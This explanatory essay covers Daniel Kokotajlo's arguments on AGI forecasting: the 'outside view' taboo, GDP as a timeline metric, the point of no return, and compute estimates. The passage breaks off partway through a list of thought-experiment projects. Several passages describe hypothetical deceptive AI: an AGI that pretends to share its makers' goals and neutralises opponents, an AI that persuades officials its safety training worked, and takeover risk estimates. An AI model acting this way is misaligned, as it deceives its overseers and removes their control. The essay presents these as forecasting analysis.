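# Daniel Kokotajlo's case for building one's own models of AGI timelines

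## Kokotajlo's objection to the "outside view"

Daniel Kokotajlo is a philosopher and forecaster who writes about when advanced AI will arrive and what will follow. He worked at OpenAI and later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, introduces him as the lead author of AI 2027, a narrative forecast of the next few years of AI development. In the article, he grades an earlier forecast of the same kind, his August 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like".

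An AI timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. The better ones give a probability distribution over years, since a single date doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. The level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Forecasters have disagreed by decades about when AGI will arrive, and much of the disagreement is about which kinds of evidence should change a timeline, and by how much.

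One method is reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a set of past cases that resemble the present one, counts how often the event in question happened among them, and uses that frequency as the estimate. In one experiment, for example, students expected to finish a homework assignment ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. Asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they said one day before the deadline. They already knew the statistic that would have given them the right forecast, but they had planned from the details of the new assignment.

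Psychologists call forecasting from the details of a case the inside view, and forecasting from the record of similar cases the outside view. *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same distinction and cites Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's 1993 paper "Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts". Kokotajlo quotes that paper's definition, by which taking the outside view means ignoring the details of a project and looking at "the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar in relevant respects".

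### From a method to a catch-all

*Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked readers to permanently "taboo" the terms "outside view" and "inside view", which is LessWrong slang for avoiding a word and saying what one means in other words. Two years earlier, Kokotajlo had summarised the research behind *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock's book on people who predict world events unusually well, and had urged his community to use the outside view far more. He changed his mind after watching how people, including himself, used the phrase. Someone had told him that since nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it), any attempt to understand one must use outside-view considerations. Kokotajlo thought this exactly backwards, because past takeoffs would be an excellent guide to the next one only if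 there had been many of them.

LessWrong users ranked the post sixteenth among those published in 2021, according to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*. Two of Kokotajlo's other essays ranked higher.

The argument of the post starts from two lists, which Kokotajlo compiled from what he admits is a fuzzy memory of hundreds of conversations. Under "outside view" he had heard people file reference classes, but also the following:

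- extending a trend, such as the growth of the world economy;
- averaging several methods by feel;
- shifting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias;
- deferring to surveys, markets or conventional opinion;
- distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction;
- citing a low prior, even one that came from raw intuition.

Kokotajlo had heard people use "inside view" to mean gears-level models, which set out which causes produce the outcome and how, so that a critic can check or change each part. He had also heard them use it for any model at all, expertise in a subject, deference to a few trusted people, and the intuitions someone has after imagining a scenario in detail.

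Small differences decide which list several of the entries belong on. Deferring to a crowd counts as outside, but deferring to three clever friends counts as inside. Extending a trend line counts as outside, unless it comes with an argument for why this is the trend to extend. Ajeya Cotra's timelines model, which estimates how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, appears on both lists. Kokotajlo attributes this to people applying the terms by comparison. Cotra's model looks like detailed inside-view work next to a forecast that merely extends economic growth, but like an outside view next to taking the word of Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. One LessWrong commenter similarly took the broad sense of "outside" to mean relying more on reference classes and less on mechanisms than the discussion so far. A term whose meaning shifts with the context can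 hardly carry a fixed amount of authority, and the commenter concluded that it is probably best to name the specific method.

### What goes wrong

Kokotajlo's first complaint is that when someone calls a claim unlikely on the outside view, the listener cannot tell how they reached that judgment. When he asked, the speaker sometimes had a real dataset, as with Tom Davidson's estimate for transformative AI, which uses four reference classes. Other times the speaker only felt that the claim was weird. Kokotajlo guessed that about 20% of uses involved a reference class. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, had a different impression, though neither man offered a count. Garfinkel replied that the people he talked to usually made clear which trend or experts they had in mind, and that asking was no great burden when they did not.

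Kokotajlo's next complaint is about a method he had seen others use and had used himself. Forecasters take some outside-view methods, add some inside-view ones if they feel expert enough, and combine them all with weights chosen by intuition. People credited this method to Tetlock, but Kokotajlo thought they were wrong. As he had summarised it, Tetlock's procedure begins by breaking a question into parts. The forecaster looks for base rates for the parts and the whole, adjusts them cautiously for the specifics of the case, seeks out other perspectives, and repeats the process until further effort stops helping. Only then does the forecaster aggregate models, reference classes and expert opinion.

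A commenter objected that "start with the outside view, then adjust" sounds much like the method Kokotajlo was criticizing. Kokotajlo pointed to two differences. First, Tetlock tells everyone to adjust, including people who don't feel expert, and has evidence that experts do badly when they rely on their own detailed reasoning. Second, Tetlock's process starts with an analysis of how the question is built, which is already a fairly inside-view step. Both points are fair, but the difference is smaller than the post suggests, because Tetlock's last step also combines unlike things, and somebody has to choose the weights.

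Kokotajlo's most important objection is that people use the phrase "outside view" to give untested practices the credibility that reference classes have from experiments. His best example is bias correction. A forecaster says that people in his circle are biased toward early dates and therefore, "in accordance with the outside view", makes his own date later. But he chooses the size of the adjustment by intuition and doesn't look for biases in the other direction. In the original research, people corrected their biases by consulting a reference class, which he hasn't done.

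Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays founded LessWrong, sharpened this objection in a comment. He pointed out that in the experiments where the outside view did well, people were predicting a new case of the same kind as the old ones, as when someone predicts how late this year's Christmas presents will be from how late they were in earlier years. By his test, a forecaster is making an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. In response, Kokotajlo added "analogy" to his vocabulary. Another commenter objected that the difference is one of degree, since even the Christmas forecast assumes that this year resembles the last ten. That is true, but the degree matters because the Christmas forecast assumes very little, whereas putting AGI in a class with, say, electricity and the steam engine assumes most of what is in dispute.

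### One sentence, rewritten

Kokotajlo asks people to name the tool they are using, not to give any tool up. He writes that every item on both lists is appropriate in some situation, including the distrust of weird claims, and that he loves reference classes and trend extrapolation. Restated in his replacement terms, the sentence "On the outside view, AGI is far off" could become any of at least seven different claims, each with its own burden of proof.

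| Tool | What the speaker would say instead | What the claim needs behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class | "Few technologies of this ambition arrived within twenty years of serious work." | A list of cases, chosen without an eye to how they ended, and a reason why AGI belongs on it |
| Analogy | "AGI is like fusion power, which has stayed decades away." | The likenesses that matter, and an account of the differences |
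| Trend extrapolation | "At its present pace this measure reaches the AGI level after 2060." | Good data, a reason to tie AGI to that level, and a reason to expect the pace to hold |
| Deference | "Most surveyed researchers expect a late date, and I am going along with them." | The survey, and evidence that such people forecast such things well |
| Bias correction | "My friends overrate AI, so I am adding ten years." | An estimate of the bias, and a search for biases in the other direction |
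| Anti-weirdness | "It sounds like science fiction." | How often claims this strange, from sources this good, have turned out true |
| Intuition | "It just seems far off to me." | The speaker's record with hunches of this sort |

Evidence against the claim in one row doesn't refute the claims in the others. For example, showing that the survey respondents contradict themselves weakens the fourth claim but not the third. Someone who uses the original sentence can switch between these claims when challenged without seeming to change position.

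*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, shows how many different things the phrase "outside view" can cover. It responds to excitement over a chart from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The post goes through several "outside views" and reports that only the last, "perhaps least pure" one supports short timelines at all, and that even this one points to something more like 2050. It also mentions that its writer sees no AGI reshaping the world and does not find chatbots particularly useful. In Kokotajlo's vocabulary, the remark about chatbots is personal experience, which has to be justified differently from a trend line, and one user's experience in early 2025 is weak evidence for a date decades away. Counting up the several outside views is informative only if each method is sound and they do not all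 rely on the same few facts.

### Models, and how far to defer

The argument so far supports using clearer terms, but someone could accept all of it and still forecast AGI entirely from precedents. Kokotajlo gave a further argument for preferring models when he replied to a reader who defended the remark about takeoff. The reader argued that if nobody has seen a takeoff, reference classes may be poor, but a causal model must be even worse because there is nothing to base it on. Kokotajlo answered that gears-level models often work in completely novel cases. Engineers worked out how to put people on the Moon by understanding the parts, without relying on a reference class.

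The example proves that a model can succeed without precedents, but the engineers relied on laws of motion that two and a half centuries of astronomy had confirmed, and they could test engines on the ground. Nobody has a comparable theory of how intelligence depends on computing power, data and algorithms, so parts of any model of AGI's arrival are guesses. The model still has a more modest advantage, which is that a critic can see the guesses, replace one and check how the predicted date changes.

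Later in 2021 Kokotajlo applied this objection to a debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano over how fast takeoff would be. He complained that it had "frustratingly much reference class tennis and frustratingly little gears-level modelling". In reference class tennis, one side cites a precedent (most technologies spread gradually), the other cites a different one (humans overtook other apes rather abruptly), and the exchange continues because no rule settles which class is right. He said his own writing on the subject was also full of historical analogies. He tentatively described "What 2026 Looks Like" as something like an attempt at gears-level modelling. For timelines, he recommended starting with Cotra's model and treating everything else as an adjustment to it.

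Kokotajlo had described himself in April 2021 as deferring to academics, economists and markets, but only mildly and grudgingly. He still lists deference as a legitimate tool, alongside the term "independent impression", which means what a person would believe if they deferred to nobody. Separating the two helps prevent double counting. Suppose ten forecasters each move halfway toward the average of the others and publish only the result. A newcomer who then defers to all ten is counting the same few opinions many times. If the forecasters also publish their independent impressions, the newcomer can see how many of them reached the view on their own.

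There is a serious case for deferring more than grudgingly, and its most developed version, by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, relies on interest rates. If people expected AI to make them far richer soon, they would save less and borrow more now. If they expected it to kill them, they would see little point in saving. Either expectation should push real interest rates up, so low rates are evidence that investors expect neither. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish calculate that if the market is wrong, investors are missing easily $1 trillion in profit on US Treasury bonds alone. An individual who claims to know better than the market has to explain why nobody is taking that profit.

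Chow and his co-authors call this the best existing outside-view evidence on timelines, but they grant that reference classes are hard to construct for something as unprecedented as transformative AI. Their outside view combines deference to bond traders with economic theory about what traders would do, and doesn't use a reference class. Once it is described that way, readers can see that they should ask whether the people who set bond prices have thought about AGI, and whether an investor who was right about it could profit before everyone else agreed or before the money stopped mattering. The argument is just as strong without the label "outside view". It is a better argument than "on the outside view, AGI is far off", and Chow and his co-authors present it as one model among several that a forecaster should consider.

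Garfinkel argued more generally that people are often very bad at causal reasoning about complicated social matters, and that Tetlock's results suggest they forecast poorly when they ignore base rates. A rough statistical method could therefore beat causal reasoning without being very good. As an example, he gave a claim then in circulation that AI had reached about the intelligence of an insect just as computers reached the computing power of an insect's brain. This seemed to imply that human-level AI would arrive with human-level computing power, perhaps soon. Garfinkel noticed that clever people had formed the same impression before. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had dated insect-level AI to the 1970s, and the roboticist Hans Moravec had thought the machines of his own day were at that level. Anyone who had considered the reference class "experts who look at current AI and see an insect"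 would have trusted the new claim less.

Another participant suggested that Bostrom's remark was little more than a quip meaning "pretty dumb", and that researchers were now making the comparison carefully. Garfinkel conceded that the more rigorous the new work became, the less the old cases counted against it, so the value of the reference class depended on how its claims had been reached. Kokotajlo agreed with most of what Garfinkel said about reference classes in the strict sense, but wanted evidence that the rest of the list deserved to be promoted in the same way.

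### Objections to the taboo

Garfinkel also doubted that tabooing the term was the right remedy, calling it "a linguistic solution to a methodological disagreement". He thought that if people rely too heavily on outside views, one should tell them so. He would have been content for people to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", since "the" suggests that there is only one. Kokotajlo replied that he would have written a different post if he thought the first list was overrated and the second underrated. He objected to the bundling, which a change of words addresses directly.

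Kokotajlo and Garfinkel came closest to disagreeing outright over how to treat weird claims. Garfinkel defined an outside view as statistical or reference-class reasoning, or, negatively, as reasoning that makes no substantial use of deduction or causal models. By that definition, distrusting a claim because it is weird counts as an outside view. An example is dismissing a stranger's flyer about a secret cancer cure made of entangled particles because nearly all such flyers are wrong. Kokotajlo answered that if "reference class forecasting" means what Tetlock studied, this reasoning cannot be an instance of it. Garfinkel conceded that the tournament forecasters had probably almost never reasoned that way, but maintained that the studies were still somewhat relevant. His concession largely supports Kokotajlo's third complaint, since two practices can share a logical form and have very different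 track records.

In a critical review of *Taboo "Outside View"* on LessWrong, Alex Altair found the post reasonable in its details but far too absolute in its advice. He argued that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", yet nobody proposes to retire those words. He described tabooing a word as an exercise for recovering why one formed the concept, after which one can go on using the word. In his experience, the distinction had often improved his predictions, while the slogan "taboo the outside view" had tended to make conversations worse. He proposed a milder rule, which was to pause before using the phrase, consider something more specific, and ask others what they mean by it. Kokotajlo called this very sensible but stood by the stronger version. He said the crux was what happens in practice, asked for examples of the harm, and thought that ideally a poll of the community would show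 whether people had applied the taboo too zealously. He accepted that he would be wrong if "outside view" named a natural category and people shared an understanding of it, since insisting on more specific words would then often just waste time, but he doubted that either condition held.

A second reviewer took up the first half, writing that the methods on the outside list use patterns as evidence, while those on the inside list rely on specific claims about the mechanisms by which things work. That seems right for most of the entries, though averaging methods by feel and deferring to a few trusted people fit badly. Kokotajlo had anticipated the objection in the post. He granted that some pattern connects the entries, but thought he could shuffle the two lists and find several other divisions at least as principled. More importantly, the reviewer's use of the words does not imply that an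 "outside" argument is better or backed by science, and without that implication most of the harm Kokotajlo describes is gone. He had himself encouraged Garfinkel to say "causal/deductive reasoning", which names one side of the same distinction and has no such reputation.

Yudkowsky worried instead that the taboo would be too weak. He feared that people who like the prestige of the outside view would switch to saying "reference class forecasting" and still choose whichever class gave the answer they wanted. Kokotajlo agreed that this was a danger but thought the new phrase would make the trick easier to catch, because listeners would be more likely to ask which class was chosen and why.

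John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, raised the most serious objection to the positive half of Kokotajlo's case in reply to the remark about reference class tennis. He argued that detailed causal models are very hard to convey. Suppose a conclusion about timelines depends on a chain of mechanisms. If the modeller starts from the conclusion and works backwards, listeners lose track. If he starts with the deepest mechanism, they cannot see what it has to do with AI, and many stop listening. Wentworth also thought that reference classes and mechanisms are less separate than people who argue over reference classes suppose. A class that feels natural is usually a set of cases under a common constraint, and the cases are evidence of how tightly the constraint binds. For instance, Christiano's precedents for a gradual takeoff rely on the idea that markets are efficient and leave no huge gains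 unexploited, and Yudkowsky replied that this constraint is weaker than Christiano believes. The two can then argue about the constraint instead of trading precedents, but only if each can follow the other's model. A listener who cannot follow it is back to deciding whether to defer to the modeller.

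## Why he rejects economic growth as a measure of AI progress

Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that gross world product (GWP), the world's total economic output, is a poor guide both to when advanced AI will arrive and to how fast it will take off. He later objected to the label "outside view", which he had heard people apply to extrapolating GWP growth, among other methods.

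### Growth as a yardstick

Cotra defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, at about 30% a year instead of about 3%, if people used it wherever it was profitable. Because the definition depends on what the software could do, slow adoption doesn't postpone the date. Kokotajlo thinks this is much better than waiting for the first year in which GWP doubles, but it still ties the date to a single ability, enlarging the economy.

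Christiano defines the speed of takeoff by economic growth. He calls takeoff slow if gross world product doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, so in a slow takeoff people would live through an economic boom before an even faster one. He put the chance of a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it at about 30%.

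David Roodman fitted a model to estimates of gross world product going back ten thousand years. In his model, a larger economy innovates more, which makes it grow faster still. In simplified form, with Y for output, dY/dt = aY^(1+b). If b is zero, output grows by the same percentage every year. If b is above zero, the percentage rises with output, and output reaches infinity at a finite date (economists call such growth hyperbolic). Roodman adds random shocks and gets a median date of 2047. Infinite output is impossible, so the date can only mean that growth becomes extremely fast before something stops it.

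In *How does David Roodman’s world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, Kokotajlo worked out what this would imply for AI by laying a ruler on Roodman's graph. The economy should more than double within four years of the arrival of transformative AI, as Cotra defines it. GWP doubles between about 2037 and 2040 on the median path, so he took 2037 as the arrival year on that path. About 20% of the simulated paths had near-infinite output by 2040. From this he inferred a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2030, though he said he may have done so too hastily.

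He advised against using the model to forecast AI. It contains little information about AI, and since 1970 the economy has grown more slowly than it predicted, so the date it gives for infinite output has kept moving later. He thought anyone who insisted on using it should move the median well past 2037 and widen the spread. He considers the model useful mainly for rebutting the claim that transformative AI would break with all historical trends.

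The slowdown since 1970 is hard to explain away. One suggestion was that the statistics miss the value of free goods such as email, but a reply in *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth* points out that growth figures for the 1700s and 1800s have the same flaw, and that people would not pay enough for these goods to close the gap. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* reports that a growth model estimated on more recent data may no longer predict hyperbolic growth. Kokotajlo had heard people use the same record to argue that transformative AI is very unlikely because hyperbolic growth has ended.

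### The point of no return

Kokotajlo argues that faster economic growth would be an effect of AI progress. He considered what else could push world growth far above its present rate within twenty years, such as space mining, fusion power or 3D printing, and found none of it likely. Growth will therefore speed up some time after AI systems gain the relevant abilities. Using trends in gross world product to predict when AI will gain those abilities is, he says, like using trends in global temperature to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn. Growth can still be evidence about AI progress, but a steady growth rate gives no information about abilities that nobody has yet put to work.

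Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters for planning is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It is probably a stretch of time rather than a single day, and it could come well before any visible takeover. Like faster growth in gross world product (GWP), it is an effect of AI capabilities, but perhaps of different ones and after a different delay. Suppose the abilities that speed up growth arrive in year g and take m years to show in GWP, while the abilities that cause a point of no return arrive in year p and take n years to do so. The gap between the two events is (g − p) + (m − n). GWP can stand in for the point of no return only if there is reason to think this gap is small, and Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks it is.

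He then lists ways the point of no return could come before AI raises economic growth. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be the power behind a political faction, but to automate ordinary jobs it would have to cost less than the people who do them. Rival superpowers might hoard their best systems instead of selling them. An AI with bad goals might only need to persuade officials that its safety training had worked and that its critics were paranoid, which many respected people would be saying anyway. Or AI research tools might improve so quickly that a later, more dangerous generation already exists by the time an earlier one has raised growth.

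These scenarios have no probabilities attached, and if each is improbable, listing many of them doesn't make it likely that one will happen. But they show that either event could come first, which is enough to rule out GWP as a stand-in. Kokotajlo also thinks the point of no return will probably come first, and to support that claim he needs to know something about the delays.

### Two ways to come apart

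Kokotajlo proposed a different definition of takeoff speed. By his definition, takeoff is slower to the extent that, before the point of no return, small failures give warning, AI systems differ from one another, people are alarmed, many projects share the lead, and the world has already become strange. He described two scenarios in which his definition and Christiano's differ, one in each direction.

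In the first scenario, new products take years to spread. Weaker AI systems make large profits, research visibly accelerates, and everyone is worried. Then someone builds an AGI that only pretends to share its makers' goals, and it neutralises its opponents before robots and self-driving cars can reach the market. By the time those products arrive, AI research is so advanced that economic growth jumps from 3% a year to 300%, with no period of 30% growth in between. This takeoff is slow by Kokotajlo's definition but fast by Christiano's.

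In the second scenario, a government requisitions its country's main computing centres and works with a leading company to scale up existing designs into a human-level AGI. An hour of its thinking costs $10,000. It is bad at handling objects but good at science and at predicting people, and it soon neutralises its opposition. But high costs, scarce computing power and leftover restrictions slow economic growth, so GWP doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though the danger arrived abruptly.

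Kokotajlo's definition is less precise than one based on GWP, so a bet about how strange the world had become would be harder to settle than a bet about GWP. He accepted this because he would rather refine a definition that captures what he cares about than use a precise one that doesn't. Readers proposed further conditions, such as whether the main actors saw each capability coming, and he came to agree that his list was incomplete.

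### Conquest before growth

His historical precedent is European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet on Roodman's graph gross world product still seemed to follow its trend since antiquity. Growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo concluded that most non-Western peoples had passed the point of no return before then.

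Christiano objected to this precedent, and Kokotajlo later wrote, in a review of his own post, that he takes the objection seriously. In the comments on the post, one person answered that growth was already extraordinary by 1700 and gave population figures, which track output fairly well in economies where most people live near subsistence. Kokotajlo replied with estimates of world output. The table gives average annual growth, with the last column calculated from his estimates.

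| Period | Population, UK | Population, Spain | Population, world | Output, world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% | 0.27% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% | – |

World output grew more than twice as fast in the two centuries of conquest as in the five centuries before, even by the figures Kokotajlo cited in his defence. He argued that an observer would not have noticed a new pattern until around 1700, because earlier bursts of growth, such as the recovery from fourteenth-century disasters, had been as fast. The commenter answered that growth should not look fast over a period long enough to include both the disasters and the recovery, yet over this period it did. Kokotajlo conceded that the precedent was weaker evidence than he had thought for a gap between growth and the point of no return.

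National accounts further weaken the historical argument. Reconstructions for the Netherlands and Great Britain have led economic historians back to the view that European economies grew steadily richer from the sixteenth century or earlier, while Asian incomes stagnated or fell. Anyone with those accounts would have seen the divergence before 1700, even though gross world product (GWP) did not show it. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than GWP. He thought the share prices of AI companies were better still, but not good.

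Part of the precedent still applies because of the timescale. Christiano had described slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the two centuries after 1500 would correspond to two to twenty years. At the fast end, growth figures would give very little warning because statisticians publish them months late and then revise them. But Kokotajlo himself warned against relying heavily on this one analogy.

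### How quickly AI reaches the economy

Despite the delays, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because he thought AI products would have much shorter development cycles than past products. Companies could then deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before anyone built a substantially better one. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but did not change his position much.

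Matthew Barnett, commenting on the post, supplied evidence for long delays by quoting the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. They write that technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer required costly restructuring, so they may even have reduced output and productivity at first. This supports Kokotajlo on one of the two delays but doesn't address the other, the time from a dangerous capability to a point of no return. It also doesn't refute Christiano, who thinks AI will differ from earlier technologies in this respect. Unlike the steam engine, a sufficiently capable AI might do the restructuring itself.

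### Growth and capability in 2026

World output has grown by about 3% a year in the mid-2020s, roughly the rate Kokotajlo took as normal in 2020. He used "acceleration" to mean growth of something like 9% or more, and that has not begun. In 2020 people were telling him that a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 implied nearly a 50% chance of 8% growth by 2025. Growth did not reach 8%, so by that reasoning forecasters should have predicted later dates for transformative AI.

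AI research has meanwhile sped up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast that Kokotajlo co-wrote, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. Christiano argued in a November lecture that AI produced more advances in mathematics in October than the previous decade had (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). Even AI companies' revenue, which is much more closely tied to the technology than GWP is, has not kept pace. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled.

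So AI can improve greatly at some tasks while economic growth stays ordinary. Proving theorems adds almost nothing to GWP directly, and better AI research adds to it only once the resulting systems do paid work. But slow adoption may not be the whole explanation. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the task lengths implied by benchmark trends with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the implied lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If real work is that much harder for AI than benchmarks are, growth lags partly because AI does not yet have the economically useful abilities. A growth rate of 3% is consistent with both explanations, and nobody can work out from it how long the delay is.

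Economic growth is even less useful for predicting when a point of no return will come. Growth could be 3% today whether people will lose control next year, in thirty years or never. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) therefore makes separate forecasts for when a capability will arrive, when it will affect the physical world and when the point of no return will come. He considers a point of no return in 2027 realistic but unlikely.

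Christiano's own timelines have become very short. He told his Toronto audience that progress had accelerated over the past year and that there was no evidence it would slow within the next four years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him on "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover, he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in control and people cannot stop them. He told Patel there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and a risk of takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%.

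These numbers are hard to reconcile with Christiano's old expectation about growth. For GWP to complete a four-year doubling by November 2029, it must have started in November 2025. With about 3% growth in the first year, the other three would need about 25% each. Unless such a boom begins almost immediately, a takeover within three years would come before the four-year doubling, and the point of no return would come no later than the takeover. A milder acceleration, such as to 9%, could still come first. Christiano may well expect one, but much of the risk he now describes lies in the kind of world that Kokotajlo said growth figures would not capture.

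The mechanism also resembles one on Kokotajlo's 2020 list, research tools that advance faster than their own economic effects. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Christiano's main short-term worry: AI companies are automating AI development, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of labour that goes into it. Such a loop could run on existing computers, without new factories or customers. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation with Kokotajlo hosted by Patel (2026), the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gave a loop of that strength a 10–20% chance over the next three years, because he thinks the evidence does not justify more. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. If Erdil is right, companies will probably have time to put each generation of AI to work before a far better one appears, which would make Christiano's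 point about short product cycles much more important.

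## Estimating how much computing power advanced AI needs

Economic output responds late to AI progress, so a forecaster would rather measure something that drives that progress, such as computing power. In a 2020 report nicknamed Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra estimated when someone could afford the computation needed to train transformative AI. Kokotajlo read the report many times and accepted its structure, but disputed one of its inputs.

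### Cotra's model

Training computation is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations by a computer. Cotra asked how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with only the knowledge people had in 2020. She answered with a probability distribution because nobody knew the number. The blogger Scott Alexander explains her method in *Biological Anchors*. She estimated how much computation a human brain does, and then how much it would take to train a neural network that does the same amount. She also made other guesses, including one based on all the computation animal brains performed over evolutionary history, and took a weighted average. Her median was roughly 10^35 FLOP. OpenAI had used about 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020. The gap is 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or a factor of a trillion.

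Three trends narrow the gap. Companies spend more on training, each dollar buys more computation, and researchers find algorithms that need less computation for the same result. Multiplied together, they give what forecasters call effective computation:

effective FLOP = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms

If effective computation grows by a factor of g every year, closing a gap of 12 OOMs takes 12 / log₁₀(g) years. With yearly doubling, that is about 40 years. Cotra's more elaborate version uses separate estimates for the near term and the long run, and her median date was a little after 2050.

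Kokotajlo found that most of his disagreements with the report hardly changed the forecast date. The exception was the distribution over training computation, where he thought much more of the probability should lie below 10^35 FLOP. He argued for this in two posts in early 2021.

### Birds and aeroplanes

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (January 2021), Kokotajlo argued that four facts about the brain are almost no evidence that transformative AI will be hard to build: it is complex, it is efficient, nobody fully understands it, and evolution took millions of generations to produce it. People who think AGI is far off often cite these facts. Kokotajlo discounted them because evolution produces intricate designs even where crude ones would do.

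Suppose that a very simple network ten times the size of a human brain would be enough. Natural selection would still not have produced one, since it would use ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal. A much longer childhood would supply more training data, but it would also give predators more time, so selection favours built-in instincts. The brain would therefore look much as it does whether AI is easy or hard. In the terms of probability theory:

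new odds that AI is hard = old odds × P(intricate brain, if AI is hard) / P(intricate brain, if AI is easy)

Kokotajlo's claim is that the fraction is close to 1, so the odds barely change.

Kokotajlo's historical example is the aeroplane. In the 1890s nobody understood how birds soar without flapping or how they steer. He imagines a sceptic who lists these mysteries and concludes that flying machines are a long way off. The sceptic's opponent considers only the power-to-weight ratio of engines, and expects a flying machine within a few years of engines matching bird muscle.

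Kokotajlo guessed, before he had any data, that an engine's power-to-weight ratio was the key variable in powered flight. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected figures for historical engines. The ratio rose over time, and powered flight arrived when engines, including the Wright brothers' own, were roughly level with bird muscle. Human muscle at its peak delivers about a tenth as much power for its weight, so the engines of the first aeroplanes may also have been the first to be clearly better than a pilot flapping or pedalling. The dataset has gaps, and many of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, which makes the engines look worse than they were. Kokotajlo thought that correcting this would not change the overall pattern. He concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane but not the decade in which it was invented.

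Kokotajlo leaves room for objections based on a property that brains have and AI lacks, but the critic must show both that transformative AI needs the property and that researchers will not discover it soon after networks match the brain in size and training time. In the case of early flight, an objection based on how birds soar would have failed the first requirement because aeroplanes do not need to soar, and one based on how they steer would have failed the second because the Wrights worked out steering in time.

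Kokotajlo tried the test on data efficiency. People learn from far fewer examples than neural networks do, but that alone is like noting that aeroplanes waste more energy than birds. He then sketched a better argument, inspired by Cotra. On this argument, an AI that runs a company or designs chips has to learn quickly, or it will make too many expensive mistakes. Networks become more data-efficient as they grow, but on the trend he described they would still fall short of people after a few more orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo called this a good argument but did not yet accept it, because he had not checked its premises and some of them looked false to him.

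Readers disputed the precedent itself. One pointed to fusion power, where the same reasoning goes wrong. Physicists have long known that the key variables are temperature, pressure and control of the plasma, and an optimist could always have said that stronger magnets would take care of the details. Stars, the natural example of fusion, are not products of evolution, so the objection doesn't affect Kokotajlo's argument about intricate brains. But it counts against his further suggestion that the details take only a few years once the key variables are in place.

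Another reader noted that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-level intelligence evolved once. This is only weak evidence that intelligence is harder to find, because large brains use a lot of energy and may seldom have helped an animal enough to make up for it. Still, it means that optimists about AI can't simply assume intelligence will be as easy to achieve as flight was.

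The third problem was Kokotajlo's own mistake. To show that raw power can replace insight, he had described a simple craft that anyone could fly if its engines were a hundred times stronger, and wrongly claimed that a low centre of gravity would keep it stable. In a later self-review, published with *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, he admitted that his example contradicted his point, and said the embarrassment made him take the possibility of missing insights somewhat more seriously. He still stands by the post. In 2021 he had already called the precedent only weak evidence, and he wanted someone to study other attempts to build what evolution had already produced. Without such a study, nobody can say whether flight or fusion is typical.

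### A trillion times more computation

In March 2021, Kokotajlo used a thought experiment, *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, to try to narrow down how much computing power advanced AI needs (Kokotajlo, 2021). A "Compute Fairy" visits the Earth in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers have the same ideas as in the real world, but projects that used 10^23 FLOP now use 10^35. Kokotajlo asks what they could build by the end of 2020, and whether any of it would be transformative, meaning that it would bring about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

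He described five projects:

- OmegaStar is a brain-sized version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, trained on some 30,000 video games and on predicting text, images and video from the internet.
- Amp(GPT-7) is a giant language model whose copies break tasks into parts and share them out, with an evolutionary search for the best ways of organising the copies.
- Crystal Nights is a simulated planet on which creatures evolve, in conditions designed to reward intelligence.
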